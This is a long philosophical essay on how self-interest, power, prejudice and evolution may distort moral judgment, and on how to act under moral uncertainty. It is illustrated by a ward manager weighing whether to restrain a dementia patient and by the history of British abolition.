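People avoid learning how their choices affect others for more than one reason. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) found that the wish to look or feel good while acting selfishly plays a part, but a much smaller one than researchers had assumed. Some people may not pay attention, or may not see why the button that reveals the information matters. Vu and colleagues found that people who chose to look were 7 points more generous than people who received the information automatically, which suggests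 that some who avoid it would have been selfish anyway.

The choosers who didn't click may have had good moral judgment. Most would probably agree that it is wrong to take a dollar when it costs someone else four, but they avoided finding out whether they were doing so. The manager could do the same by never visiting the ward at lunchtime. If someone later asked whether his staff treated patients cruelly, he could truthfully say that he had seen no sign of it.

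### How power affects what people notice

Information often doesn't reach people with power, so they don't have to avoid it. One reason is that they need it less. In *Controlling Other People*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1993) argues that people pay attention to those who control what happens to them. A junior nurse who wants a decent rota learns to read her manager's moods, but he can run the ward without reading hers. The patients matter to him in other ways, but their unhappiness rarely makes his day worse, whereas a family's complaint about a broken hip can.

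This account of incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show that powerful people are generally worse at reading others. Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu (2015) reviewed studies of social position and accuracy in reading other people, and found mostly small relationships that varied a good deal between studies. A manager may be good at reading faces but have no occasion to look at the faces of the people their decisions affect.

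### Whose word counts

Even when someone speaks up, the listener may not believe them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. One of her examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of rape. The evidence in court shows he is innocent, but the jurors can't bring themselves to believe him over a white woman.

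Giving someone less credibility is not always unjust. A confused patient who says it is 1974 is wrong about the year, and the staff are right not to believe him. It would be unjust to also dismiss his complaint that the band hurt, since people who are confused about the date can still be the best available judges of their own pain. Fricker recommends that hearers learn to notice where prejudice may have lowered their trust and raise it to compensate. This is sensible advice, but a hearer who can't see her own prejudice won't know when or how much to correct for it. The litigation experiments suggest that people are poor at seeing their own bias.

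False beliefs about race can distort how medical staff judge and treat pain. Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked 222 white American medical students and trainee doctors about supposed biological differences between black and white people, such as whether black people have thicker skin. About half endorsed at least one false claim. Those who endorsed more of them rated a black patient's pain lower than that of a white patient with the same condition, and recommended less accurate treatment for the black patient. Those who endorsed few or none did not show this bias in treatment. The cases were written descriptions, so the study doesn't show how often real patients suffer as a result.

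### Wrongs without a name

A person may also lack the words for what is being done to her. Fricker describes the case of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and whose boss repeatedly groped her. She became ill with stress, left her job and applied for unemployment benefit. When the form asked why she had left, she could only put "personal reasons", and her claim failed. She later described what had happened to a group of other women and found that nearly all of them had similar stories. While planning how to protest, they named it "sexual harassment".

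Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. People with influence over law, journalism and scholarship contribute disproportionately to a society's shared concepts, so other people's experiences are more likely to lack a name. Wood's boss also had no word for his behaviour, but this did not disadvantage him.

People can understand a wrong even when they lack a shared word for it. Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) points out that marginalised people often develop concepts for their own experience, which others decline to learn. Wood knew that something was wrong, even if officials did not recognise her description of it.

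The name given to a wrong can also hide it. In 1781, the crew of the British slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captive Africans into the sea. The case came to court as a dispute over whether insurers had to compensate the ship's owners for lost cargo. Everyone in the courtroom knew what the crew had done, but the court was not asked to decide whether it was murder. The example of the ward is milder. If staff record the plucking at the knot as "agitation", they describe it as a symptom of dementia, and nobody reading the notes will recognize it as a complaint.

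### White ignorance

Fricker's examples mostly concern a particular hearer or a missing concept, while the philosopher Charles Mills examines how whole societies sustain such errors. In *White Ignorance* (2007), he describes a kind of ignorance in which race plays a crucial causal role, and he counts both false beliefs and the absence of true ones as ignorance. It affects what people notice and which concepts they use, as when European settlers saw "savages" on "empty" land. It also affects what societies remember, through their textbooks and monuments, and whose testimony can correct the record. These effects reinforce one another, because people who trust the textbooks have no reason to seek the testimony that would make them doubt what they were taught.

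The ignorance Mills describes doesn't include everything that white people happen not to know. It doesn't require ill will, and people who aren't white can share it. He also thinks white people's interests as a group help sustain it. His account is useful in the dispute over whether the Greeks were unable or unwilling to see that slavery was wrong. A person born into such a society may fail to see something because others refused to look at it in the past, even if he never refused to look himself.

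The claim that racial motives cause ignorance of history is hard to test, because most people are ignorant of most history and some would have been just as ignorant without any racial motive. The best evidence would be that people from a dominant group know a good deal about the past in general but are conspicuously ignorant of the parts that discredit their group, because chance and laziness would not explain that pattern well.

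### Does power make people hypocrites?

Psychologists have also tried to test directly whether power changes moral judgment. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), the best-known paper, by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky, reports five experiments. In the first, participants recalled a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. Some then judged how acceptable it was to exaggerate travel expenses, while others had a chance to cheat by misreporting a dice roll that nobody else saw. Those who had recalled having power condemned the exaggeration more and appeared to cheat more. Different people did the judging and the rolling, so the experiment doesn't show anyone condemning their own behaviour. Later experiments reported that powerful participants judged the same offence more leniently in themselves than in others.

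The year after the paper appeared, it emerged that Stapel had invented data for many of his studies. Three university committees investigated his work, and their joint 2012 report established fraud in 55 publications. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* was not among them, and the journal did not retract it. That is some reassurance, but it does not show that the paper's results are reliable. The committees also criticised careless research practices in Stapel's field more widely, and honest researchers can easily get a false positive from experiments as small as these.

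Nobody seems to have published a large direct replication of the hypocrisy result. A related experiment by Galinsky and colleagues in 2006 suggested that people who had just recalled having power were worse at taking someone else's perspective. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated it with more than 2,000 students at 20 sites and did not find the effect.

So it would be unwise to rely on the claim that feeling powerful makes people hypocrites. Writing about a time when you were in charge is also a poor substitute for holding power for twenty years. The case that power distorts moral judgment depends much more on self-interest and on information failing to reach powerful people, neither of which requires power to change anyone's character.

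### How Britain came to condemn slavery

If the powerful are cut off from the information that would correct them, the correction may have to come from outside. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues this in *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), using Britain's abolition of slavery as her case. She thinks that people who hold unaccountable power over others tend to confuse what they want with what is right, and that moral arguments alone rarely correct this. Slaveholders had heard the arguments against slavery and had counterarguments based on scripture, property law and the supposed nature of Africans.

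In Anderson's view, contention changed minds. Contention is public action that makes a moral claim and is hard to ignore. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789 and toured Britain with it. People who could not vote signed petitions, 519 of which reached Parliament in 1792 alone, and many families gave up slave-grown sugar. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose up, and the colonists' brutal reprisals caused outrage in Britain. Less than two years later, Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire.

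Defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people were contented, or incapable of governing themselves. Resistance worked partly because it provided evidence against these claims, which are harder to maintain about an author who argues his own case in print, or about people who organise a revolt across an island. Pressure can therefore correct a moral error by supplying facts as well as by making them harder to ignore.

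Historians disagree about how much of Britain's move to abolish slavery was moral. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery largely because it had become less profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still valuable when Parliament banned the slave trade. Even if Drescher is right, historians cannot test how much difference the petitions and the revolts each made. Those who voted for abolition also did not necessarily see enslaved people as equals. Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

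The history looks like the correction of an error because nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, but it can't prove this to someone who doubts it. Public pressure alone isn't evidence that a view is true. In 1780, for example, the Protestant Association brought Parliament a petition with tens of thousands of signatures against easing the laws on Catholics, and days of rioting followed.

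Anderson's answer is to look at how a change of mind came about. A change is more likely to be an improvement if it removed a known source of bias, for instance by making people listen to those they had shut out. This test separates the two cases. Slavery depended on silencing the enslaved. Colonial courts generally refused to hear their testimony against white people, but abolitionists brought some of it to the British public. The petitioners of 1780 wanted to keep a minority shut out. The test isn't conclusive, since people can listen to everyone and still reach the wrong verdict, but they don't have to agree on the right verdict before using it.

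### Do the less powerful see more clearly?

Standpoint theory holds that people with less power can have an advantage in understanding how a society treats them. In *Learning from the Outsider Within*, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1986) gives the example of black women who worked as servants in white American homes. They saw how the families lived when no guests were present, and they also knew their own communities, which their employers rarely visited. Unlike their employers, the women had to understand both worlds to get through the day.

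In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), the philosopher Alison Wylie argues that oppressed people have an advantage only on certain subjects, chiefly the workings of the arrangements that disadvantage them, and that this advantage depends on the circumstances. She rejects the reading, common among critics, that standpoint theory makes oppressed people automatically right. Their position gives them better evidence and more reason to examine it, but it doesn't guarantee that they understand their mistreatment. They usually have to work that out together, as Carmita Wood and the other women did.

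Gerhart and colleagues (1994) asked emergency medical staff to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury, and only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive. Among people who had such injuries, 92% said they were. The staff had far more medical training than the patients but still badly misjudged what the patients' lives were like.

People with less power have interests too, and these can bias their judgment. In the litigation experiments, plaintiffs tended to expect more than the judge awarded, just as defendants tended to expect less. Less powerful groups can also have interests opposed to each other's. In Jamaica, communities of escaped slaves known as Maroons won their freedom by treaty in 1739, and in return agreed to hand over anyone who escaped later. People can also adapt to bad treatment. Someone who has worn a band at every meal for three years may say he doesn't mind it,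 because he has stopped expecting anything else.

Their information is also limited. A patient knows what the band feels like, but not how many people on the ward have fallen this year or what another nurse would cost. The manager has those facts, and they bear on whether he is acting wrongly.

Defenders of standpoint theory can accept nearly all of this, because their claim is comparative. Everyone's interests affect their judgment, but some people's errors are challenged more often than others'. If a patient exaggerates, a nurse, a manager and perhaps a doctor will say so. If the manager is wrong in his own favour, the people best placed to tell him are those he least needs to listen to. So an extra hour listening to patients will probably teach him more than an extra hour with his deputies, even if the patients are no more honest or impartial.

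This reply seems right, but it supports listening to people with less power rather than deferring to them. The manager can learn from the patient what the band is like, but still has to weigh that against the falls. The reply also favours the new nurse less than it may seem to. She has less power than the veteran, but she isn't tied to a chair either, so both of them are guessing what that is like.

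## How far to trust a moral impression once its cause is known

The bands seem acceptable to the manager, but he has a stake in their being acceptable. This should lower his trust in the impression, though it doesn't show that the impression is wrong, since many convenient beliefs are true. We can calculate how much his trust should fall.

A moral impression supports a verdict only if the impression is more likely to occur when the verdict is true than when it is false. If a smoke alarm rings constantly, its ringing is not evidence of fire, even though it rings during every fire.

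### What the manager's impression is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the manager starts with even odds that restraint on a ward like his is acceptable. If he had no stake in the matter, restraint would seem acceptable to him 95% of the time when it is acceptable and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Across 200 wards, half of which use restraint acceptably, it would seem acceptable to him on 95 of the acceptable wards and 10 of the others. So when restraint seemed acceptable to him, he would be right 95 times out of 105, or about 90% of the time.

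Suppose his staffing problem raises the 10% to 80%. Restraint now seems acceptable to him on 175 wards, and he is right about 95 of them, or 54%. The impression may feel just as convincing as before, but it justifies only four percentage points more confidence than he started with.

If the stake raised the figure to 95%, the impression would leave him at 50%. A debunking argument can by itself remove the support that the impression gave, leaving him with whatever other reasons he has. But telling him "you only think that because it suits you" gives him no reason to believe that the bands are wrong.

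A verdict against his interest is stronger evidence. With the same stake, he sees wrongness on 20 of the 100 wards where restraint is wrong, missing the other 80, and on 5 of the 100 where it is acceptable. If the bands strike him as wrong, the probability that they are is therefore 20 out of 25, or 80%.

| | If restraint seems acceptable, chance that it is | If restraint seems wrong, chance that it is |
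|---|---|---|
| **No stake** | 90% | 95% |
| **Stake in its being acceptable** | 54% | 80% |

The 80% is lower than the 95% he would reach without a stake because, on these figures, the stake makes him miss more wrongs without reducing his false alarms. If the stake also cut his false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, an impression of wrongness would again justify about 95% confidence.

For other starting points, the rule is easier to state in odds:

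odds after the impression = odds before × (chance of the impression if the verdict is true ÷ chance of it if the verdict is false)

The ratio in brackets is 9.5 for his favourable impression without the stake, about 1.2 for the same impression with it, and 4 for an impression of wrongness despite the stake. If he had begun 90% sure that the bands were acceptable, the impression of wrongness would raise the probability that they are wrong from 10% to about 31%. He could reasonably still think they were probably acceptable, but with much less confidence.

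In practice he doesn't know these percentages. The litigation experiments measured how far people's judgments moved when they took a side, but calculating error rates would require knowing which wards were really in the wrong. He can still tell which way his stake biases him, and so which of his impressions to discount.

### Debunking moral beliefs in general

The manager's stake undermines one impression of one practice, but the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce have argued that evolution may undermine moral beliefs in general. Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you discovered that someone had slipped you this pill, you should stop relying on the belief until you had checked it, even though it might still be true. Joyce thinks natural selection has shaped our moral beliefs in much the same way.

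*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the fact that some values help their holders to leave descendants. A creature that saw kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young, and its values would die out. The most widely held values are the ones we would expect from this, such as favouring one's own children over strangers and returning favours. Street suggests that if humans had evolved as lions did, men might feel called upon to kill other men's infants. On her account, natural selection shaped inherited tendencies rougher than beliefs, like a chimpanzee's apparent sense that being groomed calls for grooming in return. These tendencies influenced what people came to believe once they could reflect and speak.

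She argues against realists, who have to explain how natural selection is related to moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there is no relation, forming moral beliefs under natural selection's influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could get there only by luck.

Realists could reply that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street considers this poor science because a simpler explanation is available. Feeling that a favour calls for a return made our ancestors return favours, which benefited them whether or not the feeling was correct. She compares this feeling to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Beliefs about numbers are different. An ancestor who counted two lions when there were three was in danger because his count was wrong.

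In terms of the manager's calculation, Street and Joyce claim that people would feel they ought to care for their children whether or not this was true, so the ratio is 1. Joyce concludes that moral beliefs lack justification, but Street thinks that most of them are fine and that realism is mistaken, since evolution would threaten them much less if moral truths depended on what people value.

The evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on are open to doubt. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical objections to them, and Street calls her own speculative. But most of the philosophical dispute is about what would follow if something like these hypotheses were true.

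A ratio of 1 returns people to the odds they would have had without the impression, which doesn't show that moral beliefs are mostly false. Street reaches that stronger conclusion by adding that there are so many possible moral systems that people would find the true one only by a fluke. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, points out that this addition doesn't depend on evolution. There are also countless consistent sets of beliefs about physics or history, so if the number of alternatives were enough to undermine moral beliefs, it would undermine all other beliefs too.

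### May anyone assume that pain is bad?

Realists have a better reply than appealing to luck. They can look for a "third factor" that links what natural selection favours to what is morally true, even if neither causes the other. Vavova describes several versions of this reply. David Enoch's assumes that survival is generally good. Natural selection favoured creatures that valued survival, so it pushed them towards a true belief without anyone having to detect its truth. Knut Skarsaune's makes the same argument from the assumption that pain is bad. Erik Wielenberg's assumes that creatures with our mental capacities have rights. A creature needs such capacities to believe that it has rights, so any creature that believes this is correct.

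These replies use moral beliefs to defend moral beliefs. Vavova compares this to a visit to the optometrist. If tests suggest you are colourblind, you can't answer by pointing at a chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue to you. You need a check that doesn't rely on your colour vision, such as a set of labelled cards.

She nevertheless thinks the evolutionary argument fails, and makes her case most fully in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*. Natural selection also shaped our beliefs about cliffs and tigers because they helped us survive, and those beliefs are generally reliable. So debunkers have to show that the moral beliefs natural selection favours differ from the true ones, not just that it favours something other than truth.

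Most people would agree that the moral beliefs evolution favoured differ from the moral truth, but largely because of moral beliefs they already hold. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* gives the example of racism. Suspicion of people who look different may have helped our ancestors survive, yet racial discrimination is wrong. Anyone who uses this as evidence that evolution misleads us is assuming that discrimination is wrong. If debunkers may assume that, realists may surely assume that pain is bad and use that belief to correct their others. If nobody may assume anything about morality, nobody can tell whether evolution led people towards the moral truth or away from it.

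One objection is that a person can recognise a bad method without knowing the right answers. Someone who guesses who the nineteenth US president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat has about a 2% chance of being right, and can know this without knowing any history. Vavova replies that this person does know something relevant, namely that nothing connects the name drawn with who was president. Debunkers would need to show that moral truth is similarly unconnected to survival, which they can't do without saying something about what morality requires.

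Koon (2024) defends the debunkers in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, while *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that they switch between two readings of their central claim, one true but irrelevant and the other relevant but false. Vavova also argues that giving up realism isn't a simple way to avoid the debunking challenge, because anyone who thinks that morality involves more than having as many descendants as possible faces it, whatever they think moral truths are.

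Her argument explains why debunking works better against the manager's impression of the bands than against all human moral beliefs. When he discounts that impression, he keeps his other moral beliefs, such as that fear and broken hips are bad, and can use them to reconsider the bands. Someone who doubts every moral belief at once has no way left to tell good influences from bad ones.

But the argument defends keeping beliefs that people already hold, and Vavova says it doesn't establish that those beliefs are reliable. She treats moral beliefs as innocent until proven guilty. That may be a fair rule when the new nurse asks whether she can keep her own view of the bands. If she wants the manager to adopt it on her word, however, he can reasonably ask for evidence that she is reliable, and the failure of the evolutionary argument doesn't provide any.

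### Why calling it perception doesn't help

David Faraci, whose regress objection came up earlier, thinks perceptualists don't do better than other realists here, though they might hope to because people have good explanations of why eyesight is reliable. In *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, he grants Preston Werner's reply that stored information can serve the same function as a moral principle, even if the perceiver doesn't believe it.

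Faraci then compares two people who see someone burning a cat. Sam believes that burning cats is wrong and infers that this act is wrong. Diane has no such belief, but her perceptual system takes her straight from the sight to an experience of wrongness. Suppose Sam's belief is merely a product of his culture, in a way that stops it from counting as knowledge. If the information stored in Diane's perceptual system came from the same culture in the same way, it would be odd to say that she knows the act is wrong and Sam doesn't. In both cases, someone has to explain why the step from burning to wrongness is reliable.

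Some kinds of perception are easy to explain. People learn to recognise chairs by trying out the word and being corrected, and an object that fits the concept they learn this way just is a chair. Recognising something as H₂O is harder to explain, because water doesn't look as if it contains hydrogen or oxygen. Somebody first had to identify those elements by other means and connect them with water. Faraci thinks most realists are in a similar position with wrongness, except that they have no other means, because every experience of wrongness they might use to check the connection already depends on a connection of the same kind.

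He makes an exception for realists who think that "wrong" simply means some natural property, such as causing needless suffering. They can explain moral perception the way everyone explains the perception of chairs. But their explanation depends on their theory of what "wrong" means, and someone who believed in moral intuition instead of moral perception could use that theory just as well.

Werner (2016) argues in *Seeing Right from Wrong* that perceptual experience can explain how people have access to moral properties even if those properties cause nothing. He has also suggested that emotion, or an evolved tendency to see things as attractive or repellent, might be part of the explanation. Faraci replies that other philosophers are suspicious of moral beliefs because they have these origins. Calling the result perception doesn't remove the suspicion, because it doesn't make the impression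 any more likely to occur when the act is wrong than when it isn't.

### Making beliefs fit together

If people can't check their moral impressions against anything outside morality, they may still be able to check those impressions against each other. You start with your judgments about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, you give up whichever you find less plausible on reflection, and you continue until everything fits. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. The manager might notice that he accepts the bands but also believes that nobody should be tied up for other people's convenience. He has to change one of these views or explain why the bands are for the patients' benefit.

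In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls began by setting aside judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. This would exclude the manager's sense that the bands are acceptable, which counts for very little on the invented figures. But excluding everything he thinks about the bands would also discard an impression that they are wrong, which counts for a good deal.

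Street objects that reflection can't remove the influence of evolution, because people can assess some values only by relying on others. If natural selection distorted all of them, then the values people use to correct the others are distorted too. The psychologist Joshua Greene calls this "garbage in, garbage out", and Werner thinks that even sophisticated versions of reflective equilibrium are open to the objection. McKay (2023) also defends the evolutionary argument in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking*. Vavova replies that the objection succeeds only if people are not entitled to rely on any basic moral belief. If a few of these beliefs are sound, people can use them in reflection to correct the rest.

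Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more general problem that doesn't depend on evolution in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone who is calmly convinced that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly, bring his principles into line with this conviction, and end up with a coherent but dreadful view. Admitting only judgments that are reasonable to begin with could prevent this. But then people must somehow tell reasonable judgments from unreasonable ones before the method starts, and how they do that is most of what needs explaining.

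The method can also make a prejudice more coherent. When most of someone's judgments are sound, the few biased ones tend to clash with the rest, which gives him a reason to drop them. But if most of his judgments share a bias, the sound one is the one that clashes. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wickedly stealing from Jim's owner. His sympathy for Jim is about the only thing in his moral outlook that conflicts with slavery. If he had made his views consistent by dropping whatever fitted worst, he might well have handed Jim over.

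So checking whether a person's beliefs cohere is a good way to find scattered errors, but a poor way to find an error that many of those beliefs share. It is useful to a manager who has thought hard about most of his job but never about mealtimes. It would be less useful to a slaveholder if slavery had shaped all his views about law, scripture and human nature.

### When equally good judges disagree

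Other people can provide a check that a person's own beliefs don't. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they have the same relevant evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. In David Christensen's example, two friends each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally accurate in the past, and neither is more tired or drunk than the other. Christensen (2007) thinks each should now be about equally confident in the two answers. This is called conciliation, and Adam Elga defended a similar view the same year.

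The probability model gives the same result under simple assumptions. Suppose two judges start with even odds, each is right 90% of the time whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, each judge's answer still has a 50% chance of being correct, but if they agree, the chance that their shared answer is correct rises to about 99%.

The model also shows why conciliation doesn't always mean splitting the difference. Suppose the new nurse judges restraint as well as the manager would if he had no stake in it. It seems wrong to her and acceptable to him. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is wrong is about 94%, because her impression has a ratio of 18 and his has only 1.2. She isn't his peer on this question, even if she is no wiser about anything else.

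He also cannot make up the difference by asking people in his own position. If a deputy with the same stake agrees with him, the probability that restraint is acceptable rises only from 54% to 59%, assuming the two err independently. If the same staff shortage sways both of them on the same occasions, the deputy's agreement could add nothing.

Kelly, a critic of conciliation, argues that someone who has assessed the evidence correctly shouldn't have to move as far as someone who hasn't, because the evidence still supports her view. This seems plausible from the outside, but the person who reasoned badly will also think he assessed the evidence correctly. Elga and Christensen therefore require each person to judge how likely the other is to be right without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Vavova notes that other philosophers question this independence requirement, and that nobody has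 worked out exactly what a person should set aside.

Judging whether someone is a peer is especially difficult in morality. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many connected questions, such as whether souls exist and what rights people have. Ann doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion, because she thinks Beth is wrong about most of what bears on it. If Ann has to set aside her views on those connected questions too, she may have too little left to judge whether Beth is a peer. Elga concludes that conciliation requires people to change their minds less in such disputes than it might appear to.

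That conclusion is convenient for anyone whose doubtful view is supported by their other views. A slaveholder could use it to dismiss every abolitionist. The ward case is easier because the manager and the new nurse agree about nearly everything except the bands, and he can judge how good she is at other parts of the job. The more two people agree on other moral questions, the more a remaining disagreement should worry them.

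Able philosophers also disagree about whether conciliation itself is correct, and if its defenders conciliate about that, they should partly give it up. Elga (2010) replied that any consistent rule for forming beliefs has to exempt itself from its own advice about when to revise a view, just as a buyers' guide can't coherently recommend both itself and a rival guide with different recommendations. Even if this reply fails, the objection is a weak reason to ignore disagreement, because the critics of conciliation mostly agree that disagreement often matters and dispute how much.

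### Trusting some intuitions more than others

The evidence of distortion is stronger for some kinds of moral impression than for others, so people could discount them selectively. Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism gives some initial weight to whatever seems true, but in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008) he argues that many moral intuitions lose much of that weight. Emotion, culture and evolved biases can distort intuitions about particular cases, while broad theoretical intuitions may come from hasty generalisation. He places most trust in formal intuitions, which constrain how evaluations fit together without evaluating anything themselves. One example is the principle that when one outcome is better than another, it must also be better than anything that the other one beats.

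It is hard to see how self-interest or disgust would make that principle seem true, so there is good reason to trust it more than a reaction to the smell of a ward. But some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, reject even this principle. Formal principles also can't settle much by themselves. The manager and the new nurse could both satisfy all of them while one ranks safety above comfort and the other does the reverse. To decide what to do about the bands, they need to judge how bad it is to be tied to a chair.

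Greene instead bases trust on how familiar the problem is. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic reactions are quick and work well on the kinds of problem that shaped them, whether through evolution, culture or personal experience. He thinks it would take a miracle for them to work reliably on unfamiliar problems, so people should rely more on deliberate reasoning there. He uses this to cast doubt on the usual reaction to the footbridge case, because that reaction depends partly on whether the killer uses his own muscles.

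The philosopher Selim Berker (2009) had already objected to Greene's earlier work that the psychology in such arguments supports less than it seems to. Experiments can show that people respond to muscular force, but to count that response as an error, the argument also needs the premise that muscular force is morally irrelevant, which experiments can't establish. This resembles Vavova's point about evolution, but it is less damaging to Greene's argument because he isn't trying to debunk morality as a whole. Many people who find the push wrong would agree, on reflection, that the use of muscles shouldn't matter by itself, and they can use that judgment against their own reaction. Anyone who thinks that the force does matter, perhaps because it involves treating the man as an object, has no such reason to discount the reaction.

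Distrusting emotion altogether is also risky. Faraci notes that Greene and Peter Singer have argued against relying on some moral reactions because they originate in emotion, and he sides with critics of such arguments. An emotion can be excellent evidence if it occurs mainly when something is wrong. Deliberate reasoning can also mislead, as when the manager concludes from a staff shortage that the patients prefer the bands.

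The speed of the new nurse's impression of cruelty matters less to the manager than whether it tracks cruelty. He can test this by trying a few different fastenings before he decides how far to believe her. If her alarm stops when the patient can undo the knot himself, she is probably responding to whether he can get up, which she and the manager can agree is relevant.

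## Choosing an act while unsure which moral view is right

The ward manager has to decide before lunch at noon whether staff will tie the man to his chair. Even after discounting his own impression and listening to the new nurse, he may still be unsure whether using the bands is wrong. He can consider that question for as long as he likes, but if he puts off the decision, the staff will use the bands as usual.

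Some of his doubt is about facts, such as how many falls the bands prevent. The rest is moral uncertainty, which would remain even if he knew all the facts. Philosophers have proposed several rules for acting under moral uncertainty, and on the ward these rules lead to conflicting choices.

### Weighing each view by its probability

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule that treats moral doubt much like doubt about the weather. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons for an act on a given moral view. An act's expected choiceworthiness averages these values, counting each view in proportion to the person's credence in it, which is their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

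expected choiceworthiness = sum, over all the views, of (credence in the view × value of the act on that view)

The rule is to choose the act with the highest total, where the values are comparable enough to add up.

Suppose the manager is torn between two views. On view A, preventing falls justifies the bands. On view B, tying up a frightened man who never agreed to it is a serious wrong, even if it saves him from a fall. The figures are invented:

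| | View A (credence 0.7) | View B (credence 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | +1 | −10 | −2.3 |
| **Don't restrain** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the bands has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, so the manager should leave them off, even though he thinks restraint is probably right. He should use them only if his credence in view A is above 10/11, or about 91%.

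The case for this rule rests on an analogy with doubt about facts. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor knows that her patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely. One drug would completely cure the first condition but kill him if he has the second, and another would do the reverse. A third would almost completely cure either. She should give him the third, although she knows that one of the others would be better. MacAskill and colleagues think moral doubt calls for the same caution, and they note that people may not know which kind of doubt they have. If the manager is unsure whether the man suffers "enough to matter", he could be unsure how much the man suffers, or how much that amount of suffering matters. It would be odd if he had to find out which before knowing whether to be careful.

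Basic moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, but this difference doesn't undermine the analogy. The 1,000th digit of π could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still treat a 7 as having one chance in ten, and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

### Comparing values across views

The advice about the ward depends heavily on the −10 that view B assigns to restraint. If we divide view B's values by ten, the −10 becomes −1, the expected choiceworthiness of restraint becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the manager should use the bands.

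Someone who holds view B could accept either number. As long as she also divides all her other values by ten, she will rank acts in the same order and take the same risks. The change is like giving a distance in miles instead of kilometres. But the manager needs to know how view B's unit compares with view A's, and he can't learn that by studying each view separately.

Finding a shared unit can be difficult even for similar views. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. One natural way to match the two is to treat saving a particular life as equally valuable on both, but the exchange rate then depends on the person's age. Suppose a drug would give Annie nine more years, and that the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. If Annie is 16, the drug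 adds 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If she is 64, the drug still adds 9 on the utilitarian view but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

Some philosophers conclude that comparisons of value between moral views are always or nearly always meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues disagree, because comparison seems easy when two views differ on a single point. If two people agree about everything except whether animals matter, they can use the value of a human life as a shared unit.

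The manager may be able to use this if views A and B agree about how bad a broken hip is and differ only over whether fear matters when the patient has forgotten it later that day. He can then ask how many broken hips would be worth accepting, on view B, to spare patients that fear. The question is hard, but its answer wouldn't be arbitrary. If the two views also disagree about why a broken hip is bad, he can no longer use hips as a common unit for comparing the views.

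### Small credences in enormous stakes

Even with a shared unit, a view the manager thinks very unlikely can determine his choice. Suppose he gives a credence of 0.001 to a third view, on which restraining a helpless person is worth −100,000. That view contributes −100 to the total, which far outweighs the other two views combined. Anyone could then control the manager's decision by describing a large enough wrong that he couldn't completely dismiss.

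The rule stops working when the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is 99% sure that he should lie, but has 1% credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity. But Doug should presumably also have some credence in a view on which letting ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and the rule gives him no way to choose between them.

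MacAskill and colleagues reply that doubt about facts raises the same problem. For example, someone might have a tiny credence that an infinitely good heaven exists and admits only churchgoers. The reply shows that the problem isn't unique to morality, but it doesn't help Doug.

Their other reply is more useful. The sum depends on the assumption that saving a life has the same value on both views. If lying is equally bad on both views instead, saving lives has far more weight on the utilitarian view, and Doug should lie. His credence in this second way of comparing the views needs to be only about one ninety-ninth of his credence in the absolute ban on lying. So a tiny credence may dominate a decision partly because of how someone chose to compare the views.

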